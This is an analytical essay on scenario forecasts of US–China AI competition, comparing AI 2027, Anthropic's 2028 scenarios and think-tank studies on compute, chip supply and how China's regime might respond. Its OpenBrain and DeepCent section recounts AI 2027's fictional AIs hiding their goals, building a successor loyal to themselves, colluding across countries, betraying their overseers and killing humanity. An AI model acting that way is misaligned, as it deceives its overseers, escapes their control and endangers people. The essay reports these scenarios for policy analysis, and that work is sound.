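# Scenario forecasts of US–China AI competition and their assumptions about how China's regime would respond

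## The scenarios and the chain of assumptions they share

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of a possible future, which its writers offer as a prediction, a warning or a recommendation. Since 2024, forecasters, think tanks and AI companies have published a series of scenario forecasts about US–China competition to build the most capable AI. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. Some forecasts also cover superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

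The scenarios differ widely on how China's rulers would respond. The best-known, *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, has two endings. In one, the Chinese Communist Party loses power in 2030. In the other, the Party stays in power until an AI that the American and Chinese systems designed together kills everyone. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a pair of scenarios from the American company that makes the Claude models, includes a future in which the United States is one to two years ahead, a longer lead in calendar time than any in *AI 2027*. In that future, Beijing subsidises its chipmakers and Chinese buyers keep trying to smuggle chips, but the scenario describes no further Chinese response.

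The scenarios differ on the regime response, meaning what China's rulers do about an AI lead and what happens to their hold on power as a result. Any forecast of that response depends on a chain of assumptions about politics as well as technology, and several of the scenarios leave some of those assumptions unstated.

### What each scenario is for

The series starts with *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that AI systems would then take over AI research, causing an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress. He also argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China throughout. The essay is now dated, but many later works share its picture of two states racing toward a technology only a few years away.

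In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper lays out a strategy rather than a story, and its best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

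*AI 2027* followed on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI, and in 2021 he had written a shorter scenario that foresaw, among other things, sweeping controls on AI chip exports. The stated goal of *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy." The year in the title was the one its writers thought most likely when they published, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

Two think-tank studies came out in July 2025. Pavel and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, sorted eight futures by whether one actor or several develop AGI and by the outcome: AGI development strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or stops before producing AGI. The futures include "Cold War 2", "Authoritarian Advantage" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing", which describes a war. The RAND team chose them for their impact rather than their likelihood, and it recommends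 no policy. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses a similar grid, based on whether progress speeds up because AI does AI research or levels off, and whether one actor or many control the result. Its five scenarios have two endings each, giving ten futures against which officials, particularly in Europe, can test their policies.

AI companies then published scenarios of their own. Around the turn of 2026 Sam Brannen of OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team wrote *AI Global Scenario-Planning* for the company's newsletter, *The Prompt*. It describes four futures for the next two years, based on how much computing capacity each country has and how widely people adopt its AI. Two favour America ("America's AI Century", "The US Standard") and two favour China ("Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", "China's AI+ World"). Anthropic published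 two scenarios on 14 May 2026. In the first, Washington tightens its controls on chip exports and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, Washington fails to act and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

The two most recent works have different aims. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence through AGI. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) featured the report in September, ahead of a visit to Washington by China's leader, Xi Jinping.

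These works differ in kind, so an objection to one may not apply to another. A prediction such as *AI 2027* is wrong if events turn out differently, and because it gives dates, readers can check it month by month. Plan A can still be a good plan even if governments are unlikely to follow it, but it would be weakened if they could not follow it or if following it would go badly. One reader came close to raising such an objection in a comment on the announcement. The reader said the plan seems to assume that by 2028 America's political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence, and doubted that politicians think this way.

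A grid of possible futures is harder to refute than a single forecast because none of its cells is a prediction. Pavel and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not meant to be predictions". A grid fails if what happens fits none of its cells, or if its two variables matter less than a third that was left out. Brannen visibly favours one of OpenAI's four futures, though, since the stated takeaway is that the United States has a clear path to lasting leadership.

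Anthropic uses its two scenarios to argue for a policy. They differ in what American policymakers do about chip exports and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Everything else follows from that choice, which explains why Beijing does so little in either future. But if a wide American lead would push China toward something drastic, the comparison leaves out a risk of the recommended policy. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its Chinese competitors short of chips. That is a reason to look hard at what its case omits, though it doesn't refute the case.

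### OpenBrain and DeepCent

Only *AI 2027* describes in detail the whole course of events from the first lead to the fate of the Chinese regime. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain, the leading American developer, and DeepCent, its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind and short of chips, and China's top leader starts to bring the country's AI researchers into one project beside a nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. OpenBrain's AIs go on to automate programming and then AI research itself, and by September its newest model, Agent-4, has goals of its own and is hiding them. A leaked memo makes the danger public in October, when DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to stop using Agent-4, and the scenario has an ending for each result, with the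 vote 6–4 in both. In the "race" ending the committee keeps Agent-4 in use. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, the US government rejects a Chinese offer to pause, and both countries fill their armed forces with AI weapons. In 2029 the two countries' AIs propose a peace under which one jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces them both, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, the President merges the leading American projects, and researchers build a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. DeepCent's AI, which has no loyalty to China, betrays the country in a secret deal with the American AI, and protests and a coup bring down the Party in 2030.

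An American decision determines which ending follows. Nothing anyone in Beijing does affects the outcome, and China behaves identically in both endings up to the vote. Anthropic's pair of scenarios is built the same way. Both works vary a decision in the United States and then have China react, or fail to react, as the writers find natural.

### Who decides in China

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has governed China since 1949 and allows no rival. It stands above the state, and ministries carry out what Party bodies decide. Its top body is the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, headed by the General Secretary, a post Xi Jinping has held since 2012. Xi is also state president, a less important office. The legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018, but that limit never applied to the Party post.

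The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Party, not the state. It takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs while also leading the Party as General Secretary. Formally, the Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, elects the General Secretary and could replace him. The last General Secretary to lose the post before his term ended was Zhao Ziyang in 1989.

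Chinese companies have much less room to resist the government than American ones do. The Party keeps its own committees inside large firms, including private ones, and the law obliges firms to help the intelligence services. Anthropic, a competitor, describes Chinese AI developers as under the Party's "jurisdiction and control". This leaves out private developers' day-to-day commercial aims, but it is fair about what would happen if the leadership gave a direct order. A firm could not go to court to stop such an order, because judges answer to Party committees too. In *AI 2027*, the President has to offer the heads of American AI companies concessions before they will accept a partial nationalisation, while the General Secretary simply starts nationalising Chinese AI research, although even he needs about a year to finish.

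The Party also controls what most Chinese people read about this. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that readers in China could open the scenario's website without special software, but Chinese-language reporting cut the coup and the revolution.

The scenarios use this system in a simplified form. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary personally makes the major decisions, first to nationalise AI research and later to offer a pause. Hawks and doves without names or offices advise him, and neither the Standing Committee nor the army's commanders act independently. This may be a fair sketch of a very centralised regime, but it leaves out almost all the people who could remove a General Secretary or refuse his orders.

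### From the lead to the regime

The scenarios link the state of AI to the fate of the Party through five questions: who leads, what the lead is worth, whether China's rulers see it, whether they bargain or attack, and whether the regime survives. The table shows the answers in the two endings of *AI 2027* and in Anthropic's two futures.

| | "Race" ending | "Slowdown" ending | Wide American lead | Neck and neck |
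|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The US, by three months in late 2027 | Level in December 2027, then the US | The US, by 12–24 months in 2028 | The US, by a few months in 2028 |
| What the lead is worth | Enough, the General Secretary fears, to cause regime change in China | The better share in a bargain between the two AIs | Deterrence, bargaining leverage and markets | No security advantage |
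| Whether Beijing sees it | Yes, from mid-2026 | Yes, from mid-2026 | Taken for granted | Taken for granted |
| Whether it bargains or attacks | Steals a model, offers a pause, then arms | Steals a model, considers war, signs a treaty | Neither | Intrudes on foreign networks, makes no larger move |
| What happens to the Party | Survives until humanity dies out | Falls in 2030 | Not discussed | Not discussed |

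Each answer limits the plausible answers to the next question. If a lead is worth little, for example, Beijing has no good reason to fight over it. But these links are loose. Governments act on what they believe, so China could go to war over a lead that would have come to nothing, or ignore one that mattered. Theft and distillation also change who is ahead, so the first question has to be asked again.

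A lead is how far one country's best AI is ahead of another's, usually measured in the months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The main material source of a lead is compute, the stock of advanced chips available to train and run AI models. In *AI 2027*, the research multiplier also matters more and more. This is how many times faster AI research goes with AI doing the work than with humans alone. With a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI yields what a week and a half would have yielded without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which *AI 2027* estimates account for about half of AI progress, with more compute accounting for the other half. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

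A month of lead represents more progress as the multiplier rises. OpenBrain's multiplier is 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August, so two months that summer bring as much algorithmic progress as humans alone would make in 20 to 50 months. DeepCent's two-month lag is therefore comparable to the gap of one or two years in Anthropic's first scenario, and possibly larger, so the size of the gap cannot explain why Beijing panics in only one of the two scenarios. The makeup of the American side also matters. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reruns the story with two more American companies only a month behind OpenBrain, because by the start of 2026 the real field looked closer than the one the group had imagined.

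The value of a lead is the most disputed of the five points. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the leading country to gain, by default, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all other states. Anthropic describes an ongoing contest with no finish line, yet it hopes to "lock in" a lead. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* treats that hope as hubris. Pavel and colleagues leave open whether a fast follower might gain the same benefits as the leader. In "Plateau", CFG's scenario in which AI progress stalls, talk of an arms race has largely faded by late 2026 because defence analysts no longer expect AI systems to give anyone a decisive military edge.

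The scenarios also assume that China's leaders consider themselves part of the race, which is separate from assuming that they notice it. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary distrusts software companies for years, then commits fully to AI in mid-2026. Colin Kahl argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the two countries are not converging on the same path to AI leadership. If he is right, China's leaders may watch an American lead in AGI grow without feeling that they are losing.

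If China's leaders do feel threatened by a US lead, the scenarios differ on how they would respond. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the race must end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". A war would probably begin with a preventive attack, meaning one launched to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. MAIM replaces open war with the threat of sabotage. China could also narrow the lead without confronting the United States, through smuggling, espionage and distillation, which make up nearly everything it does in Anthropic's account.

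The last link in the chain is whether the regime itself survives. Rulers like China's can fall through elite defection, when senior officials, officers or security forces withdraw their support, and this has a base rate, meaning how often it has happened in comparable past cases. The scenarios mostly focus on other mechanisms. In the "slowdown" ending, the Party falls because its own AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress protests. Anthropic fears the reverse, because authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and powerful AI could remove that dependence. In both accounts the Party uses AI to police the population, and the outcomes differ because the AI obeys in only one of them. The regime's survival therefore depends less on anything about China than on whether Chinese engineers can build an AI that does what the Party tells it.

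## How the scenarios calculate which country leads

*AI 2027* includes a calculation of which country leads that a reader can largely redo by hand. The forecasters start with each country's share of the world's advanced chips, then estimate how many of those chips a single project can gather and how fast that project's research goes. Many readers objected that the result underrated China, and the AI Futures Project defended the numbers in a follow-up essay, *Why America Wins*.

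### From national chips to one project

AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips, China about 15% and the rest of the world 10%. It expected those shares to hold through 2027. The best chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies, and since 2022 Washington has barred TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. Chinese companies still get some through loopholes and smuggling, but the group estimates that they pay about 60% more for computing power than they would without sanctions. It also estimates that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did.

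The scenario itself puts China slightly lower, at 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. That is as much computing power as 3 million H100s, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. China added half of this compute in the previous twelve months: about 800,000 H100-equivalents from the Chinese company Huawei, 450,000 through smuggling and 250,000 through legal imports.

The group has China trailing the United States by only three to six months through 2028, although the United States has five times as much compute. The lead is that short because building the best model depends on how much compute one project can use rather than on the national total. Both countries split their chips among separate projects. When the group wrote, Google, probably the American company with the most, had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5–10%, and the Chinese developer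 DeepSeek had barely 1%. A country with fewer chips can therefore catch up by pooling them. In the scenario, Beijing starts pooling in 2026 and gets 10% of world compute, out of China's 15%, into one national project. American chips stay scattered, and the leading company ends up with 15–20%, at most twice the Chinese project's share.

The group regards this as generous to China. It assumes that Washington continues to enforce its chip sanctions poorly, that Beijing centralises almost everything while American companies barely centralise, and that Beijing finishes centralising by 2027. Dropping any of these assumptions widens the American lead.

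OpenBrain's compute lead over DeepCent could grow very quickly. In August 2027 DeepCent has 10% of world compute, OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. The White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad authority over industry, to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%, giving it five times as much compute as DeepCent instead of twice as much. China has no similar reserve because it has already pooled nearly all its compute. A Chinese leader would have to worry about both the present gap and the much larger one that the US government could create by decree.

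The last step converts compute into research speed. In August 2027 OpenBrain's research multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. DeepCent's is lower because it still uses Agent-2, which it stole in February, while OpenBrain uses Agent-3, and because DeepCent has half as many chips for running copies of its model and testing their ideas.

### How a two-month gap grows

This calculation uses figures from *AI 2027* but does not appear in it. An "ordinary month" is the algorithmic progress that human researchers would make in a month without AI. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and makes 10 ordinary months of progress per calendar month, so it is 20 ordinary months behind. Over the next month, OpenBrain adds 25 and DeepCent adds 10, which widens the gap to 35 ordinary months. DeepCent would need 3.5 calendar months to cover that at its own pace. In general, if AI multiplies the leader's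 rate of progress by L and the follower's by F, the follower's lag grows by L/F − 1 months every month, or 1.5 months in this case.

| 2027 | August | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in ordinary months, at 25 against 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Lag in months at DeepCent's pace | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Lag in *AI 2027* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The scenario's lag grows far more slowly than the calculation implies. The mismatch grows when Agent-4 arrives in September and raises OpenBrain's multiplier to about 50. If OpenBrain kept that multiplier through October, DeepCent would be 11.5 months behind by November if its own multiplier stayed at 10. To be only three months behind, DeepCent would need a multiplier of about 24 from August onwards.

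The sum leaves out several things that could keep the follower close. Before China loses its last spy at OpenBrain, it learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, so DeepCent can skip research that OpenBrain had to do. Ideas also leak through published papers and researchers who change jobs. DeepCent's multiplier could also rise above 10, because each better model it trains speeds up work on the next one. A stolen model moves the follower forward at once and, because the model does the research, speeds up the follower's progress from then on.

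None of this gives exactly a three-month lag. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the gap "to lengthen", but how much they lengthened it seems to depend more on a judgement about leaks and imitation than on the multipliers. In a fast intelligence explosion, the length of the lead therefore depends heavily on security at the leading company. A two-month gap can grow to most of a year within one season if nothing leaks, but it almost closes if a current model leaks.

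### Talent, energy and home-made chips

Critics of the calculation pointed to China's researchers, electricity and growing ability to make its own chips. On talent, AI Futures Project replies that algorithmic secrets leak so easily that neither country can stay far ahead on ideas. It also argues that the United States draws gifted immigrants from around the world, which offsets China's larger population and larger number of science PhDs. Finally, it argues that extra researchers add less than one might expect because they need compute to test their ideas. It bases this on its own model of the intelligence explosion, in which AI multiplies the pool of researchers by 1,000, each as good as the best humans, but progress becomes only 25 times faster. The group writes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" on that scale.

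The model's own figures imply that extra researchers do matter. If 1,000 times the researchers produce 25 times the progress, and returns diminish at a steady rate, then doubling the researchers speeds up progress about 1.4 times and quadrupling them about 1.9 times. That is close to the 1.5 to 2 times compute advantage the group assumes for the leading American project. The true effect is probably smaller, since the AI researchers in the model are better than most human ones, but not negligible. The reply is more convincing for late 2027, when AI copies do most of the research and the number of copies depends on chips. For the years before that, it rests mainly on leaks and immigration.

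The group answered that China could not make enough good chips of its own to matter by 2027. Huawei's chips relied on silicon wafers from TSMC, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC lacked the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Later estimates support this answer. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei produces roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. A fuller analysis by Epoch AI, the research group that published their summary, puts Huawei's 2026 production at 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's shipments at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, Huawei produces only 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

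High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint on China's AI chip production in 2026, though *Why America Wins* mentions it only in passing. Advanced chips need this memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data, and Chinese firms make little of it. Huawei had been using a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

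Moving production to China has also made each chip weaker. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which used processor dies from TSMC, has about 76% of the performance of an H100. Its successor, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC and does about half as much arithmetic as an H100. Huawei made the processor dies smaller, probably because SMIC's less mature process yields too many defective large ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950, though the two may be level in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some kinds of work.

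Energy is the Chinese strength that commentators cite most often. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, described a vast build-out of power supply that could help China narrow the gap. AI Futures Project had already argued that a country needs chips before it needs the electricity to run them, and that the United States could find enough power to avoid a bottleneck by 2027–28. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia supports the first point. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted cooling equipment on satellite images to estimate the site's power, then used chip sales as well to estimate its compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), those chips run on 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts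 per H100-equivalent. *AI 2027* assumed about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent at its imagined Chinese mega-site. China therefore uses some of its extra electricity to make up for less efficient chips.

The group accepts that all these replies hold only for a limited time. It writes that China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion comes in the 2030s. By then China may have enough good chips of its own, and its electricity would matter more. Apparently, one of the forecasters also commented under *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online post about a Huawei system that links 384 chips. The commenter gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, when China might master extreme ultraviolet lithography and American developers would run into power shortages.

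Which country leads therefore depends partly on when the intelligence explosion happens. With weak enforcement of chip sanctions, the group expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, it expected a large lead to last until 2035 or later. The group's more recent Plan A assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, which is at the end of the period in which the group was confident of an American lead. Epoch AI's figures point to a longer American lead, because they put Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If the lead does vanish by then, foreign chips or copied models are more likely causes than Huawei's factories.

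### How much of the lead is up to Washington

Anthropic gives no comparable calculation for the 12-to-24-month lead in its first scenario. It makes the lead conditional on Washington changing its policy to curb distillation and to stop Chinese developers from smuggling in American computing power or renting it abroad. Anthropic cites a study estimating that with tighter restrictions the United States would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector, compared with five times in *Why America Wins*. It then argues that the advantage compounds, because companies with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use stronger models to build the next ones. This is the same mechanism as in *AI 2027*, but Anthropic does not show why 11 times the compute would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months rather than a shorter one.

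Smuggling is the easier of the two channels to quantify. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If the whole sum had been spent on Nvidia B300s at about $40,000 each, it would have bought around 150,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what China smuggles in a year in *AI 2027*. A single alleged scheme of that size makes the scenario's figure plausible.

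Chinese companies can also use American chips without smuggling them, by renting them abroad. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote use of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close that gap, but as of May the Senate had not passed it. The loophole weakens any calculation based on national shares, including the one in *AI 2027*, because a chip in Malaysia that trains a Chinese model does not clearly belong in either country's total.

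In distillation, Chinese developers train their own models on answers from an American company's model, which they collect in bulk through thousands of fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, one of the companies affected, this gives them near-frontier ability at a fraction of the cost. Distillation still requires some compute, so tighter chip controls could hinder it too.

Anthropic's projected lead of 12 to 24 months therefore follows only if these channels are what keeps Chinese models close. AI Futures Project instead thinks that constant leaks of algorithmic secrets, including what rivals learn by talking to a model, keep the leading American and Chinese developers within about a year of each other. It doubts that governments could stop these leaks by 2027–28, because researchers would quit if the state confined them to a military base without phones. If this is right, closing the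 two loopholes Anthropic identifies would lengthen the American lead, but a two-year lead would require more secrecy than either country has managed.

The disagreement is about whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that American strategy should depend on this question, as well as on whether AI progress leads to superintelligence and whether China is really racing for the frontier. (Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser.) Copying is easy if rivals can steal a model, distil it or train well on older hardware, but hard if the frontier depends on a combination of hardware, data and institutional know-how that no one can download.

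Sullivan and Feldman add that the reason copying is easy matters for chip controls. If China has built a good supply of its own chips, controls are essentially useless. If it relies on distillation and theft, controls still delay China, though they do less than they would if copying were hard. The evidence on Huawei's output strongly suggests that China relies on distillation and theft. China is short of domestic chips, yet its models stay close to American ones, so something other than Huawei's production is keeping them close.

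The original diagram in OpenAI's *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, as described in DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, plots America's relative computing capacity against its adoption of AI. It doesn't measure a lead in months, and neither axis measures how good the models are. In "The US Standard", China builds up its compute but its models lag, and American companies win markets through trust and alliances. In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding compute while China gains on price and scale of use. In both futures the country that gains compute fails to gain the lead, which could not happen in the calculation behind *AI 2027*. This is partly because the two works define leading differently. OpenAI's scenarios concern market share, which builds up over years, so a few months' difference between models matters much less than it does in the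 intelligence explosion of *AI 2027*.

### What had held by the end of 2026

The American half of the calculation has held up better than the Chinese half. Epoch AI found that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other American companies own chips too, so the 75% in *Why America Wins* looks about right and may be low. But ownership may overstate how much compute America has for its own use, because Chinese customers may be renting some of it.

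The 15–20% share for the leading American project is more doubtful. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power capacity the company disclosed. *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain 2.5 million in late 2025. Nvidia's 2026 shipments alone come to 23 million, and 15% of those would be about 3.5 million, twice OpenAI's total. American compute is at least as spread out among companies as the scenario assumed, so a merger ordered by Washington would make an even bigger difference than the jump from 20% to 50%.

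No one outside China knows precisely how much compute China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using compute without requiring suppliers to identify their customers. Chip sales give a partial check on estimates. *AI 2027* forecast that Huawei would produce 2 million 910Cs in the year to mid-2026 and counted each as 0.4 of an H100, which gives 800,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold 907,000 of these chips in total by the end of March 2026, but they count each as 0.76 of an H100, which gives about 690,000. The forecast overestimated the number of chips and underestimated the performance of each, and the two errors nearly cancel.

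The scenario's forecast for the following months looks less likely to hold. It forecasts that China's stock will grow from 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 to about 5 million by February 2027. Huawei's entire output for 2026 is less than half of that increase, so most of the increase would have to come from abroad.

In *AI 2027*, China's mega-site holds 2 million H100-equivalents by February 2027 and 5 million by August. No known Chinese site was close to that size by December 2026. Horinger, probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, has 81,000, about a twenty-fifth of the February figure, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 by early 2028. The largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, and the record for the largest site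 has been doubling every seven months. A Chinese national project could still link many smaller sites, as OpenBrain does in the scenario, but these figures do not show whether Beijing has tried to build one.

DeepSeek's case shows how much a leading Chinese developer can do with Huawei's newest chips. Hart's *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (2026) describes a reported plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version with more and faster memory, at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. At half an H100 each, they would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly the capacity of Horinger. The plan would use half of the roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek said in December that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for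 its V4.1 Flash model.

Training a new model is harder than serving users, however. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. In May, Anthropic cited government and media reports that DeepSeek had trained its then-latest model on American chips that the United States bans from sale to China. But the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats whether that claim is plausible as one of the main open questions about China's hardware. If Chinese developers can train frontier models on domestic chips, export controls constrain them less, though the shortage of chips remains.

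The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in chips. *AI 2027* put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026. In May 2026 Anthropic reported estimates that American systems were at least several months ahead. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. All this is consistent with a lag of several months and hard to reconcile with one of a year or more.

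A ranking can't establish exactly how many months the leader is ahead, and it probably understates the lead because it compares only released models. Kokotajlo and colleagues made this point about DeepSeek's R1, which appeared only a month after OpenAI's comparable o1. OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months before releasing it, so the real gap was wider than the gap between the release dates. The larger multipliers, 25 against 10, remain untested because they are forecasts for August 2027.

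The future gap depends partly on American chip licences, the input to the calculation that a single decision in Washington could change most. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so those exports would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate and match the whole stock that *AI 2027* imagined China having in mid-2026.

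Both *AI 2027* and Anthropic also assume that China takes every foreign chip it can get. Hart reported in September 2026 that the controls had led Chinese buyers to avoid American chips even where licences exist, but this came from a small trade site and is hard to reconcile with reports of smuggling and offshore rental. Chinese-made chips can't readily replace American ones. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported the same month that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home. In Anthropic's neck-and-neck scenario, Huawei's data centres spread across the world because American chips are meeting China's own needs, but by late 2026 China was short of chips at home. If Hart's report is right, China caused some of that shortage by avoiding American chips.

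## What a lead in AI would allow one state to do to another

An American lead in AI would endanger China's rulers only if Washington could use it against them. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the General Secretary believes Washington could easily use it to cause regime change. He offers a pause for this reason and because he fears that the AIs themselves are out of control. The scenario treats his belief about regime change as correct, but American AI never attempts it in that ending, so readers don't learn how it would work. The Party does fall in the "slowdown" ending, where China's own AI betrays it.

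Aschenbrenner gave a fuller argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. By his estimate, the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. If superintelligence produces a century of military progress in less than a decade, a lead of two or three years would be about equal to the coalition's. He thought even a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

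At ten years of military progress per calendar year, however, the three-month lead in *AI 2027* amounts to only two and a half years of progress. The Gulf War is also an awkward precedent for regime change, because Saddam Hussein survived it even though Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition chose not to march on Baghdad, and Saddam crushed large revolts within weeks and stayed in power until an American ground invasion in 2003.

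Anthropic makes the weaker claim that an overwhelming American advantage, as in its first scenario, is "a powerful deterrent to aggression" and gives Washington leverage over Beijing. To deter China, the United States needs only to make war look like a bad choice, but to disarm China or topple its government, it would have to win a war without unacceptable losses. Anthropic could therefore be right about deterrence even if the General Secretary is wrong about regime change.

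### Why nuclear weapons matter so much here

China had roughly 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, which it can deliver from submarines, trucks, silos and aircraft. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, bases his argument against a decisive strategic advantage on such arsenals in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a weak state is safe from invasion by a far stronger one if it has a secure second strike, meaning it can retaliate after absorbing an attack. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its arsenal protects it, and the United States has been unable to make it give up its weapons.

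Fearon compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the winner. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the side with the better army. NATO relied on this in the Cold War. The historian Niall Ferguson recounts in a Hoover Institution (2026) paper that limited nuclear war became integral to NATO's plans for defending Europe against much larger Soviet forces. A present-day example, from the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, is that the United States is 15 times wealthier than Russia but still can't impose its will on Moscow.

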